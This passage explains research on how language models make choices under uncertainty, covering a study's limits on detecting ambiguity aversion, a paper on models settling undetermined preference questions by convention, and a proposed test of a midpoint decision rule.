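Helzner states that his study doesn't test for aversion to ambiguity, because his method assumes that each model has a single set of probabilities. The models' choices also revealed little about those probabilities. A model might avoid an uncertain bet because it assigns a low probability to winning or a low value to the prize, and the method could barely distinguish these explanations with realistic amounts of data. High sensitivity therefore isn't evidence that a model treats unknown possibilities as equally likely.

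Some models appear to settle undetermined questions by convention. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) examines questions that can't be answered from the stated preferences alone. The models it tested answered anyway by making predictable assumptions, such as completing a partial list in alphabetical order. Offering "uncertain" as an answer eliminated this behaviour in some settings but not others, so the lack of a way to express uncertainty can't be the only cause.

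In a more direct test of the midpoint rule, researchers would tell a model the best and worst possible results of an unfamiliar option and the value of a familiar alternative. They could then raise the value of the alternative until the model switched to it. A model that followed the rule would switch at the midpoint of the range, and a more cautious one would switch earlier. Repeating the test with different bounds would show whether the model was using them.
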